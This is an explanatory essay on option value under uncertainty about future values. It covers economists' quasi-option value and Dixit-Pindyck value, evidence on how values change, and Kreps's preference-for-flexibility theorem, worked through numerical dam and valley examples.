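# Keeping future options open when future values are unknown: cluelessness and option value

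## The argument and the ignorance it starts from

Option value is the extra worth an act has, beyond its direct benefits, because it leaves later choices open. Economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, largely to decide whether to build on wild land, and philosophers later applied it to choices whose effects may last for centuries. It is attractive for such choices because nobody can say with confidence what people in the distant future will value, and some of what people do today will be irreversible. Many writers conclude that the present generation should keep a variety of futures possible, even if doing so leaves it somewhat worse off.

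A recent version of the view is Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about how society should approach the arrival of AI far more capable than humans. Philosophers and novelists since Plato have described scores of ideal societies. Many of these now look dystopian, and a perfect society designed today would probably look just as bad to later generations. Forethought therefore recommends aiming for a waystation, a condition from which society can still steer towards a good outcome, and lists "preserving optionality" among what this might include.

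### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. People today do not know what later people will value, or what is worth valuing.
2. Some acts close off choices for good.
3. Later people will know more than people today do.
4. Later people will be able to act on what they know, and willing to.
5. Acts that keep choices open therefore have an added value, which a decision-maker should weigh against their cost.

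Each step can fail. Later values may be easier to predict than the argument supposes. An act that looks final may turn out to be reversible for a modest sum. People may learn nothing as time passes. Later people may have stopped caring or lost the power to choose, for instance through lock-in (a state in which a society's values, institutions or distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time). Even if the first four steps hold, they show only that openness has some value, which may be less than the value of what is given up to preserve it.

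### A valley and a dam

Suppose a government can dam a river and flood the valley upstream. Flooding the valley is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects later, or can do so only at a cost nobody would pay. The definition includes cost because engineers can usually drain a reservoir.

The government does not know whether people thirty years from now will treasure the wild valley, but it can assign a credence to the possibility that they will. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means "as likely as not". The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence that it will happen.

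This example uses invented numbers and ignores interest rates. The government has a credence of 0.5 that later people will treasure the valley and 0.5 that they will be indifferent to it. An unflooded valley is worth 100 to them if they treasure it and nothing if they are indifferent. A reservoir is worth 60 to them either way. Building it now is worth another 5 to the people who live in the meantime.

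| Choice | If later people treasure the valley | If they are indifferent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood now | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Protect the valley for ever | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait, and let later people decide | 100 | 60 | 80 |

A government that compares only the first two rows will flood. Waiting beats both, because later people keep the valley only if they want it. Had they waited and learned nothing, they would have done best to flood after all and get 60, so learning accounts for 20 of the 80. (Economists call that 20 the quasi-option value.)

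Flooding now can still be better than waiting. If the reservoir brought 25 in the meantime instead of 5, flooding now would be worth 85, and the government should build at once even though learning would still be worth 20. The EA Forum's *Option value*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also warns that the ability to delay can have positive value even when acting now is the better choice. The choice also depends on the credence that people will treasure the valley, but with the original numbers, that credence only has to exceed one in eight for waiting to beat flooding.

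The calculation fails more easily at step four. Suppose later people might not act on what they learn, and would then leave the valley as it is, whether or not it is wanted. Waiting then beats flooding only if the chance that they will act is more than 50%.

People may be unwilling to act later because they get used to losses. The economist Horowitz, in *Preferences in the Future*, gives the example of the passenger pigeon, extinct since 1914. People would fight hard to save it if it were dying out now, but they hardly miss it because they have never known a world with passenger pigeons. Horowitz builds a small model of a policy-maker who can pay to protect the environment now, or wait and pay only if it deteriorates, which has a 50% chance of happening. Waiting and then acting if necessary has a welfare score of 11,612.5, compared with 11,450 for protecting now and 11,400 for never protecting,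 so the policy-maker waits. But if the environment does deteriorate, its poorer state comes to feel normal and repair no longer seems worth the price. The plan that looked best then turns out to be the worst of the three. A policy-maker who foresaw this would protect the environment now.

Horowitz also offers a counterexample, the Hetch Hetchy valley in California. Long after it was flooded, people still wanted to remove the dam and restore the wild canyon, although plans to do so had come to nothing when Horowitz wrote.

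### Three kinds of ignorance

The government in the example could be ignorant of the dam's effects, such as how fast silt will fill the reservoir or whether the fish downstream will die. Surveys and trials can answer many such questions before construction begins, and people with opposite values can agree on the answers. Effects over centuries are much harder to predict. When there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad remote effects, with no clear way to weigh them, philosophers call this complex cluelessness.

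A government that could perfectly forecast how flooding a valley for a reservoir would affect silt and fish might still not know what later people will want. They may love hiking, or they may have no use for valleys. If the aim is to satisfy their wants, the right choice depends on those wants, which later people will know with little or no research. But they won't have the valley if it has been flooded. Ignorance about wants is therefore a reason to preserve things, and a variety of them, since a valley serves tastes that a second reservoir does not.

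Moral uncertainty is different again. It is uncertainty about what is in fact good or right, as distinct from what people will want. Perhaps the animals in the valley have claims of their own, or perhaps it is wrong to move villagers against their will whatever the compensation. If so, a later generation that unanimously wants the reservoir could be unanimously mistaken, and an intact valley would do nothing to correct them. They would just flood it themselves. What helps against this sort of error is the ability to discover it and change course, which takes free inquiry, laws that people can revise and money in reserve. (Anyone who thinks that nothing is good except people getting what they want will see little left over here once the question about wants has an answer.)

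Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that present-day society is probably doing something seriously wrong without knowing it. The first is inductive. Most other societies have done so, and this one is probably no exception. The Romans, in Williams's example, congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people. The second argument is that current practices could be horribly wrong in many separate ways, and small chances add up. With twenty independent possible wrongs, each at a credence of 0.05, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The actual possibilities are unlikely to be independent (several might depend on whether animals matter morally, for example), and the more positively correlated they are, the lower the figure.

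The inductive argument has a weakness that affects step three. Every generation judges its ancestors by its own standards, so even an aimless drift in values would look like progress to the latest generation. The historical record is better evidence that values change than that they improve, and people today have a reason to defer to their successors on moral questions only if values improve.

Williams concludes that society should treat intellectual progress as an urgent moral priority, save resources and cultivate flexibility, so that it can change its policies quickly. This list doesn't include preserving particular things, such as a valley, and doing so can conflict with preserving society's ability to change course. An irrevocable treaty to protect the valley would take the decision away from later people, while a profitable dam might add to the savings that a wiser society would need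 to change its policies. The advice to keep options open is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which kind of ignorance it is meant to address.

### How far values move

Step one is partly an empirical claim, and economists have mostly assumed the opposite. Horowitz observes that in almost every study of the problem, analysts assume future citizens will have the same preferences as present ones.

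American opinion on same-sex marriage shows how wrong that assumption can be within a generation. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of adults in favour of legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 69% in 2024 and 65% in May 2026. Republicans accounted for most of the fall, with their support dropping from 55% in 2022 to 37%. Support fell six points among independents and stayed at 87% among Democrats. The 2026 poll reached 1,001 adults, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026), so a yearly change of a point or two could be noise, but the six-point fall since 2022 probably is not. A forecast made in 1996 that opinion would stay the same was off by 44 points after 26 years, which is well within the life of a dam, and one that extended the trend in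 2022 got the direction wrong.

Even fast change can be predictable. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) tested the theory that an opinion gains support when people can defend it with arguments that both liberals and conservatives accept, such as appeals to harm or fairness. They measured which side of each question had that advantage and registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the next wave of the General Social Survey, a large American survey, came out. That wave included 60 of the opinions, and the forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of them, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

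The forecasts were much worse at predicting the size of changes in opinion, explaining only 13% of the variation. Their accuracy also varied widely by subject. On homosexuality, they easily beat an assumption of no change, with a mean squared error of 3.7 against 14.9. On whether to allow speeches in favour of a military overthrow of the government, they did worse than that assumption (160.8 against 128.2), plausibly because a mob had attacked the US Capitol during the survey period. Without the 14 questions that touched on that attack or on the protests after George Floyd's murder, the success rate on direction rises to 76%, but the researchers had not planned that exclusion in advance.

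So "unknown" is too strong, at least over three years and for questions pollsters already ask. Strimling and colleagues expect their method to do better over longer spans, as the effects of single events fade. Their forecasts run to 2030, which will give some idea of whether the decline since 2022 is temporary. However, forecasts this accurate would not make flooding the better choice. If a forecaster who is right 68% of the time says that later people will be indifferent to the valley, the government might keep a credence of 0.32 that they will treasure it. Waiting is then worth 72.8, which is still more than 65.

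People may also underestimate how much their own values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly women and nearly all recruited through the website of a French television show about happiness. In the part on values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as success, security and hedonism. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, for example 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life. The younger group expected less change than the older group remembered, and the gap persisted, though smaller, among people over 50. In a separate experiment, 170 people would pay an average of $129 to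 see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now.

The study's obvious weakness is that the researchers did not follow anybody over time. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the older group's memories might be wrong, and that the concert comparison was unfair because people know what their old favourites went on to record. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial check on memory from a different sample that took personality tests about ten years apart. The change in that sample matched what people remembered and exceeded what they predicted, but there was no such check for values. Jarrett also noted that someone who expects to change, but cannot tell in which direction, does best to predict no change. This is a good objection to calling the result an illusion, but it does not count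 against step one, which describes exactly this ignorance of direction.

Later studies are mixed. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tracked 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, and measured personality, values and, in the second group, performance on a quiz. Participants underestimated how much they would change by 0.72 standard deviations, and mostly failed to foresee changes for the worse. But they also underestimated past change, so the gap between memory and prediction, which the 2013 study had measured, was small (0.18). *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) followed 2,390 American adults for about 18 years and found no general illusion, since 36% expected too little change in their life satisfaction, 38%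 were accurate and 26% expected too much. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared the beliefs of 887 Americans with panel data on 166,971 people in four countries. It found that people rate personality among the most stable features of a life, although its average levels change about as much as those of self-esteem or life satisfaction.

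The evidence that people underestimate how much they will change is decent for personality and weaker for values. All of it concerns how individuals change as they get older, so it doesn't settle Jarrett's question of whether people make the same mistake about their society's future. The opinion polls are a better guide for a decision about what other people will want in a hundred years.

Some future needs are still easy to foresee. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. Forethought suggests a counterpart for whole societies, which might include scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. People in 2200 will want safe drinking water, for example. In the valley, this is a reason to build the dam if a town downstream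 depends on the reservoir for clean water or flood protection, because those needs are predictable and the tastes that determine the wild valley's value are not. The reason is weaker if the town could get its water some other way, since people in 2200 may not care whether their water comes from a reservoir.

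## How economists put a value on delay, from 1964

Weisbrod (1964) was the first economist to write about option value, in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*. He considered a privately owned park, perhaps one with giant sequoias, whose entry fees do not cover its costs. The owner will close it, and reopening it later may be expensive or impossible. Yet some people who have never bought a ticket would pay to keep the park open in case they want to visit one day, even if they never do. The owner cannot collect that money at the gate. Weisbrod thought this could justify a subsidy or public ownership, and he applied the argument to hospitals and urban transit as well.

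Later economists defined Weisbrod's value as the option price minus the expected consumer surplus. The option price is the most a person would pay today to keep the park available, whether or not they later visit. The expected consumer surplus is what access would be worth to them beyond the entry fee if they wanted to visit, multiplied by the chance that they will want to. If the option price is always larger, a study that counts only the expected surplus will undervalue every park.

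Cicchetti and Freeman concluded in 1971 that the difference is never negative. Schmalensee (1972), in *Option demand and consumer's surplus*, found that it can be positive, negative or zero, depending on people's preferences and circumstances. Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, reconciled the two results, and economists now generally accept that the difference can be positive or negative.

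Suppose someone has a 50% chance of wanting to visit the park, in which case access is worth 36 to them, so their expected surplus is 18. Their satisfaction is the square root of their income, counting the 36 as income if they want the park and it is open. In the first case, they will want the park only if their income drops from 100 to 64 and they can no longer afford to go abroad. They would pay up to 19 to keep it open, because it works like insurance and helps them most when they are poor. In the second case, their income is 81 whether or not they want the park. The park then adds risk, as a lottery ticket would, and they would pay only 17. Weisbrod's option value is the amount they would pay minus the expected surplus, so it is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, although their dislike of risk is the same in both.

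Schmalensee also found that the value disappears if people can insure themselves at fair prices against changes in their income and tastes. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, the evidence suggests that studies make no major error by leaving it out and using expected surplus alone. An argument for keeping options open therefore needs a firmer basis than this value.

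### The valley calculation

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher derived a premium on preservation that exists even if the decision-maker does not mind risk. Henry also derived such a premium in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) and a companion article published the same year. The premium comes from the prospect of knowing more later.

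Another valley example uses simpler numbers than the dam and has two periods, now and later. Developing the valley is irreversible and yields 1 now and 6 later. Preserving it yields nothing now. Later, the preserved valley will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chance, and the government can still develop it then and get 6 instead. The table gives the expected total under three assumptions about what the government can do later.

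| First choice | It can never develop later | It can develop later, but learns nothing | It can develop later, and first learns what the valley is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Preserve now | 5 | 6 | 8 |

If the government must choose now or never, preserving is worth 5, the average of 10 and 0, and developing is worth 7, so developing is better. If it can postpone development but will learn nothing in the meantime, it will later choose a certain 6 from developing over an average of 5 from preserving. Waiting would only lose the early payoff of 1, so developing now is still better, by 7 to 6.

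If the government will learn the valley's worth before it chooses again, it will keep a valley worth 10 and develop one worth 0. Preserving the valley now is then worth half of 10 plus half of 6, or 8, compared with 7 for developing it now. The quasi-option value is what learning adds once the government has decided to preserve, which is 8 minus 6, or 2.

The odds are the same throughout, and the government is no more cautious in the last column than in the others. The research may well show that the valley is worthless. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, similarly argues that the prospect of better research is itself a reason to conserve more tropical rainforest now, even though the research could show that the forests are less valuable than people currently believe. Loggers can still cut down a standing forest after bad news, but good news is useless once the forest is gone.

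Henry used the term "irreversibility effect" for the general claim that someone who expects to learn more before making later choices should take a less irreversible position today. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested whether people behave this way by giving them portfolio and investment decisions with different amounts of information to come. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction. However, the experimenters set out the options and the information for the participants, whereas a government deciding about a real valley would first have to notice that learning is possible.

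### Hanemann's formula

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, analysed the idea in a more general form. Let P be the later payoff from a preserved valley and D the later payoff from developing it, either of which may be uncertain, and let E stand for the expected value. Then:

quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is the government's expected payoff if it learns P and D before choosing the larger. The second is its expected payoff if it must choose without learning them, and so picks the one with the larger average. In the valley these are 8 and 6. The result can never be negative, because a government that learns the truth can always ignore it. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The formula doesn't depend on aversion to risk, and the payoffs can be in money or welfare.

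The same 2 is also the expected loss from the mistake that waiting prevents. A government that develops now will regret it only if the valley turns out to be worth 10, in which case it loses 10 minus 6, or 4. The chance of that is one half, so the expected loss is 2. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes this expected loss as a "shadow tax" on development, meaning the charge that would lead a developer to make the right choice even if they ignored the possibility of learning more. If no possible finding would change the decision, the tax is zero.

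Quasi-option value therefore depends on how widely the possible values are spread, as well as on their average. Suppose the valley will be worth either 7 or 3. The average is still 5, but learning is now worth only 0.5, and the government should develop at once. If the valley will be worth either 5.5 or 4.5, learning is worth nothing, because development is worth more in either case. But if the valley has a one in four chance of being worth 20 and will otherwise be worth 0, the average is again 5 and learning is worth 3.5. Someone who thinks a species or a landscape probably has no value but might have enormous value has a much stronger reason to wait than someone who is fairly sure its value is modest.

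*Option Value: Theory and Measurement* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) illustrates the amounts involved with a partly hypothetical case. In the 1970s, a deliberate search in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in Mexico, turned up a perennial wild relative of corn. It was immune to several major virus diseases, and breeders hoped to use it to produce corn that grows back every year. If somebody had cleared the land first, the opportunity would have been lost. Fisher and Hanemann imagined a planner who has to decide before the discovery whether to preserve or develop the land. They gave preservation a 25% chance of any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and development a 90% chance of a benefit, up to $7 billion.

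On average, development was worth far more in the later period, at $3.111 billion against $0.763 billion, but the quasi-option value was still $328 million. The planner should develop the land immediately only if this earns at least that much more in the meantime than leaving it alone, whereas a planner who ignored learning would develop it for any immediate gain. Fisher and Hanemann took the supply and demand for corn from a published estimate but assumed the odds, and the $328 million depends heavily on those odds.

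Hanemann described quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, since it measures what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to preserve. Learning is worth less to a government that is still free to choose. It could get 7 by developing now without any research, and research raises that to 8, so it should pay at most 1 for the research. If it used the quasi-option value of 2 as its budget for studying the valley, it would overspend. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the quasi-option value is never smaller than the unconditional value of information.

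### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

Business investment raises a similar problem. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most investment spending is largely irreversible, because a firm cannot get its money back, and that firms can usually wait for news about prices and costs before investing. Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory in a widely read 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. They treat an opportunity to invest like a financial option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, and should count the option's value as part of the cost of investing.

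Zhao gives a simple example in *Real Options and Environmental Economics*. A project costs $84 and is expected to bring in $10 a year forever. At an interest rate of 10%, this income is worth $100 today, so investing now yields an expected profit of $16. But by next year the investor will know whether the income is going to be $5 or $15 a year, which are equally likely. The investor will drop the project if the income is $5, because it would lose money, and invest if it is $15, for a profit of $66. The expected profit from waiting is half of $66, discounted by a year, which is $30. This is more than the $16 from investing now, so the project is worth postponing even though it looks profitable today.

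Dixit and Pindyck define option value as the most the investor can expect if free to wait and learn, minus the most they can expect if they must decide now whether to invest. In Zhao's example it is $30 minus $16, or $14. In the valley it is 8 minus 7, or 1, which is half the quasi-option value.

The two are easy to confuse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they are equivalent. His proof cancels out the first-period payoffs, which is valid only if postponing is the better choice both with and without learning. In the valley, postponing is better only with learning. Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that the two values differ. Traeger (2013) derived the general relation between them in a working paper, *What's the Option?*, published in a journal the next year as *On option values in environmental and resource economics*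 (2014).

Traeger needs two more quantities, both of which come from the table. The net present value of developing is the gain from developing now instead of never, which is 7 minus 5, or 2. What Traeger calls the simple option value is the benefit of being able to develop later even if nobody learns anything, which is 6 minus 5, or 1. When the project is worth doing on a now-or-never basis and waiting is better still, as in the valley, the relation is:

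Dixit–Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value

With the valley's numbers, this is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The full formula has corrections for other cases. For example, if development paid 3 now instead of 1, developing now would be worth 9 and waiting would be worth 8. The Dixit–Pindyck value would then be zero, because nobody has to use an option to wait, but the quasi-option value would still be 2.

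A decision-maker should therefore use the two numbers differently. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value is enough to show that waiting is better. With quasi-option value, the government first has to add the simple option value, and should develop now only if the net present value is larger than this sum. In the valley, the net present value is 2 and the sum is 3, so the government should wait. If it forgot the simple option value, it would compare 2 with 2 and conclude that the timing doesn't matter. Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck value the more straightforward rule, and quasi-option value more useful for seeing where the benefit of waiting comes from.

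Official guidance sometimes confuses quasi-option value with Dixit and Pindyck's option value. The OECD chapter distinguishes the two and refers readers to Traeger, but then defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the better of developing now and preserving for ever. In the valley example that gives 8 minus 7, or 1, which is Dixit and Pindyck's value. Two studies of the same forest could therefore agree on all the facts but report quasi-option values of 1 and 2, because they define the term differently.

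### Irreversibility, learning and the cost of delay

The case for preserving the valley holds only if development is irreversible, the government learns the valley's worth in time, and the delay does not cost too much.

Suppose first that the government can restore a developed valley. A valley worth 10 is only 4 better than the 6 from development, so if restoration costs 4 or more, it is never worth paying for, and the calculation is the same as if restoration were impossible. If restoration costs 3, the government would restore a valley that turned out to be worth 10, and developing now is worth 7.5, still less than the 8 from waiting. Developing now is better if restoration costs less than 2, and it is worth 9 if restoration is free.

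Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain why the advantage disappears. The correction that a planner should make for learning is the value of information if they preserve, minus its value if they don't. Information about an irreversibly developed valley is useless, so in the standard case there is nothing to subtract. If restoration is free, information is worth 2 whichever choice the government makes first, and the two values cancel. The only thing left to compare is the payoff in the first period, which is 1 for development and 0 for preservation. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reaches the same conclusion about firms: when an investment is reversible, uncertainty has no effect on when to make it. (The correction would be negative if information were worth more after development than after preservation, as it would be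 if preservation were the choice that nobody could undo.)

Many real decisions are partly reversible. According to the OECD chapter, a forest that farmers clear may grow back as secondary woodland that looks much like the original but differs ecologically. How irreversible the clearing was then depends on what people later value about forests, such as the view or a particular beetle.

Learning is harder to guarantee. If nobody learns anything before the second choice, the quasi-option value is zero and the government should develop now. If the research might not finish in time, waiting is better only when the chance that it will is more than one half, because the government gets 8 if it waits and the results arrive in time, 6 if it waits and they don't, and 7 if it develops now.

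The research also has to be accurate, so knowing that more will be learned later is not enough to justify waiting. Suppose a study reports whether the valley is worth 10 or 0, but can be wrong in either direction. If it is right 60% of the time or less, its findings should never change the government's decision, and it is worth nothing. At 70% it is worth 0.5, less than the payoff of 1 lost by waiting. Waiting beats developing now only if the study is right more than 80% of the time.

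Arrow and Fisher's argument also requires that learning not depend on development. Fisher and Hanemann defend this assumption in their 1989 paper, arguing that people find out whether a wild plant is useful by studying it and would learn nothing about its usefulness by building on its habitat. The assumption is reasonable for plants but less so for a new technology, whose effects may become clear only once people use it. In such cases, learning can favour acting early.

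Learning is easier to count on when the unknown is what later people will want, since they can consult their own wishes. In their 1986 paper, Fisher and Hanemann apply the argument to pollution on these grounds: later generations who place little value on an ecosystem can resume polluting it, but those who value it highly may be unable to repair it. (Economists have also built separate models for people who are unsure of their own future tastes.)

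Waiting gives up the early payoff from development, even when learning is certain. In the valley that payoff is 1, and waiting is the better choice as long as it is below 2. This calculation treats later benefits as equal to present ones, but economists usually discount them. If each unit of later benefit is worth only a fraction of a present one, developing now is worth 1 plus 6 times the fraction, and waiting is worth 8 times the fraction, so waiting is better only if the fraction is more than one half. For benefits thirty years away, a discount rate of 2% a year gives a fraction of 0.55, so the government should wait. At 3% the fraction is 0.41, so it should develop. People who agree on everything else can therefore reach opposite decisions because their discount rates differ by one percentage point.

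An investor also loses more by postponing a better project. Traeger compares two projects that each cost 1 and have an even chance of failing, in which case they pay nothing. The first pays 2 if it succeeds, so it breaks even on average. Postponing it loses nothing, so waiting to learn is better at any discount rate. The second pays 4 if it succeeds, and an investor should postpone it only if a unit of benefit in the later period is worth more than two-thirds of a unit today.

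All these calculations assume that the government must develop either the whole valley or none of it. Hanemann warned that some of the conclusions need modifying when partial development is possible. In Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper, the main result still holds in a two-period model in which each additional hectare of development brings a smaller benefit and research removes all uncertainty. A government that expects to learn develops no more land at first than one that does not, and usually less. But the shadow tax per hectare no longer equals the total value of learning.

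### How large the value is in practice

Few studies have estimated quasi-option value for real environmental decisions. The OECD chapter describes one by Bulte and colleagues (2002) on tropical forests in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty about the forests' value justifies more conservation than if that value were known. But this effect mattered considerably less than more conventional questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world and how much their value will rise as they grow scarcer. An earlier study by Albers and colleagues (1996) had a consistent result. Two studies are not much to generalise from, but they are a reason not to assume that the value of waiting will decide most cases.

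Quasi-option value corrects a calculation that left out the possibility of deciding later. A calculation that already includes that possibility needs no correction, so a planner cannot simply add quasi-option value to a forest's other benefits, such as timber, tourism and clean water. The OECD chapter stresses that it is not another service the forest provides.

Surveys of the public have produced larger figures, though not always in favour of the environment. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people about improving the water quality of Clear Lake in Iowa, either at once or after a year in which they could learn more about its value to them. The compensation people implicitly required for giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what they were willing to pay on average. The value of waiting therefore counted against committing to the clean-up at once. The sample was only 158,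 so the percentage is uncertain.

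## Choosing for people whose tastes are unknown

Botanists can test whether a wild plant resists disease, but nobody can find out today what people will enjoy a century from now. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962, published in a book in 1964), the economist Koopmans treated uncertainty about future tastes as a reason to keep choices open. He split a decision into two stages. A person first chooses a set of opportunities and later picks one item from it, when their tastes may have changed.

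*Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a Pontifical Academy of Sciences meeting, records Koopmans explaining the idea to other economists. A decision-maker might give up some satisfaction now "in order to leave open more doors in the future", for instance by building equipment that can make many kinds of goods. Suppose a specialised factory yields 10 if people turn out to want its product and 3 if they want something else, while a versatile factory yields 8 either way. The versatile factory is better unless the credence that people will want the specialised product is above 5/7, or about 71%. Koopmans thought the general idea was important but hard to formalise, and he had made little progress on it.

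### A menu now and a dish later

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) formalises the preference for keeping options open when future tastes are unknown. Economists usually explain the result with a restaurant example. A diner must choose a menu today for a dinner several months away, and will choose a dish from it on the night.

Let x, y and z be menus, each of them a set of dishes, and let x ∪ y be the menu with every dish from both x and y. The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as", and ~ means "exactly as good as". Kreps assumes that the diner can rank all the possible menus consistently, and adds two axioms:

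1. Extra dishes never make a menu worse. If x contains every dish in y, then x ≽ y.
2. If extra dishes add nothing to a menu, they add nothing to a longer menu that includes it. If x ~ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ~ x ∪ y ∪ z.

To see why the second axiom is plausible, suppose that adding steak to a fish-only menu makes it no better. The diner must then expect to like fish at least as much as steak whatever their mood on the night, and this will still be true if the menu also has soup.

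Kreps proved that anyone who satisfies these conditions ranks menus as if they were using the formula

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), taking the maximum over the dishes b in x.

Here, s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is the value of dish b under that taste, including the weight the diner gives the taste. The diner finds the best dish on the menu for each taste and adds up the values of those best dishes.

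Suppose the diner might crave fish or might crave steak, and would be fairly happy with soup in either case.

| Menu | Best dish if they crave fish | Best dish if they crave steak | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Steak | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Soup | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Fish and soup | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Steak and soup | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Fish and steak | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 20 |

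If the menu can have only one dish, it should be soup. But soup adds nothing to a menu that already has fish and steak, because it is never the diner's favourite. So a compromise that suits everybody fairly well is a good choice for someone who has to commit now, but it may not be worth preserving for someone who can keep several options.

The decision about the dam has the same form. Flooding the valley leaves later people a menu with only a reservoir, while waiting lets them choose between a reservoir and a wild valley.

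Kreps's theorem derives a list of possible tastes from the way a person ranks menus. Someone who knew they would crave fish would be just as happy with a fish-only menu as with fish and steak, so a diner who strictly prefers the longer menu to fish alone and to steak alone must be unsure which they will want. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, measure the complexity of a person's choices by the smallest number of rankings that can explain them. One ranking is enough for a diner who is sure of their tastes, while the diner in the table needs two.

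### What choices between menus can reveal

The list of tastes that Kreps derives is not unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with a person who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With three dishes, at least two quite different lists explain this preference.

- The person expects to like exactly one dish, which could be any of the three. That dish will be worth 1 and the others nothing, so menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3.
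- The person expects to have one of three full rankings: fish, steak, soup; or steak, soup, fish; or soup, fish, steak. The top dish is worth 3, the next 2 and the last 1. Menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 6, 8 and 9.

Dekel and colleagues solved this by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin flip between steak and soup, and we add a coin flip between fish and soup. Someone who will like only one dish gains nothing from the addition. If they like fish, they can already have it. If they like soup, the old coin flip already gives them an even chance of it. If they like steak, the new coin flip can't give it to them. But someone who might value soup at 3, fish at 2 and steak at 1 would gain, because with those tastes the new coin flip is worth 2.5 and everything else on the menu is worth 2. A person's choice between the two menus therefore shows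 which list of tastes they have in mind.

In the general result, the list of possible future tastes is essentially unique if later choices between lotteries follow expected value and the person doesn't care about being able to toss a coin between things already on the menu. Dekel and colleagues can then compare two people's uncertainty about their future tastes by comparing their lists.

This still does not show how likely the person thinks each taste is. A dish worth 10 under a taste with a credence of 0.5 adds 5 to the total, as does a dish worth 20 under a taste with a credence of 0.25. A likely, mild liking therefore looks the same as an unlikely, strong one. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) extends the model by letting the menu and the credence in each taste depend on facts about the world that everyone can observe.

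Dekel and colleagues also dropped the axiom that extra dishes never make a menu worse. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake, and a generation that fears its successors will give in to temptation may want to leave them fewer choices. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, Cheung and Wang (2026) analyse another reason for wanting a shorter menu: other people may judge a decision with hindsight. In their example, a physician could make an experimental treatment available alongside two standard ones. This would raise the expected benefit to the patient from 6 to 6.5, because the physician would use the new treatment only after a favourable test. But it would also increase the average gap between the treatment that turns out to have been best and the one the physician chose, from 2 to 3.5. A physician who gives a unit of that gap more than a third of the weight of a unit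 of benefit would rather not have the new treatment available. Officials who expect an inquiry into whatever they do with a valley could prefer not to have the choice for the same reason.

### Tastes that are not on the list

Some economists read Kreps's model as covering unforeseen events. A diner who cannot imagine what might happen before dinner may still imagine wanting fish or steak. Nehring (1999) similarly links the preference for flexibility to unforeseen events that people anticipate in a general way. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?*, therefore class this work as a theory of unawareness (not having conceived of some possible outcomes) rather than one about people who know what could happen but not how likely it is.

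Dekel and colleagues are more cautious. They leave open whether anything is really unforeseen if the diner can foresee every way they might feel about the dishes. Their theorem describes a person who behaves as if they had a list of tastes, but who might be acting on a hunch. A planner who wants to use the formula to make a decision has no such hunch from which to infer the tastes, so they must write down the tastes and their weights themselves. Any taste they leave out has no effect on the result.

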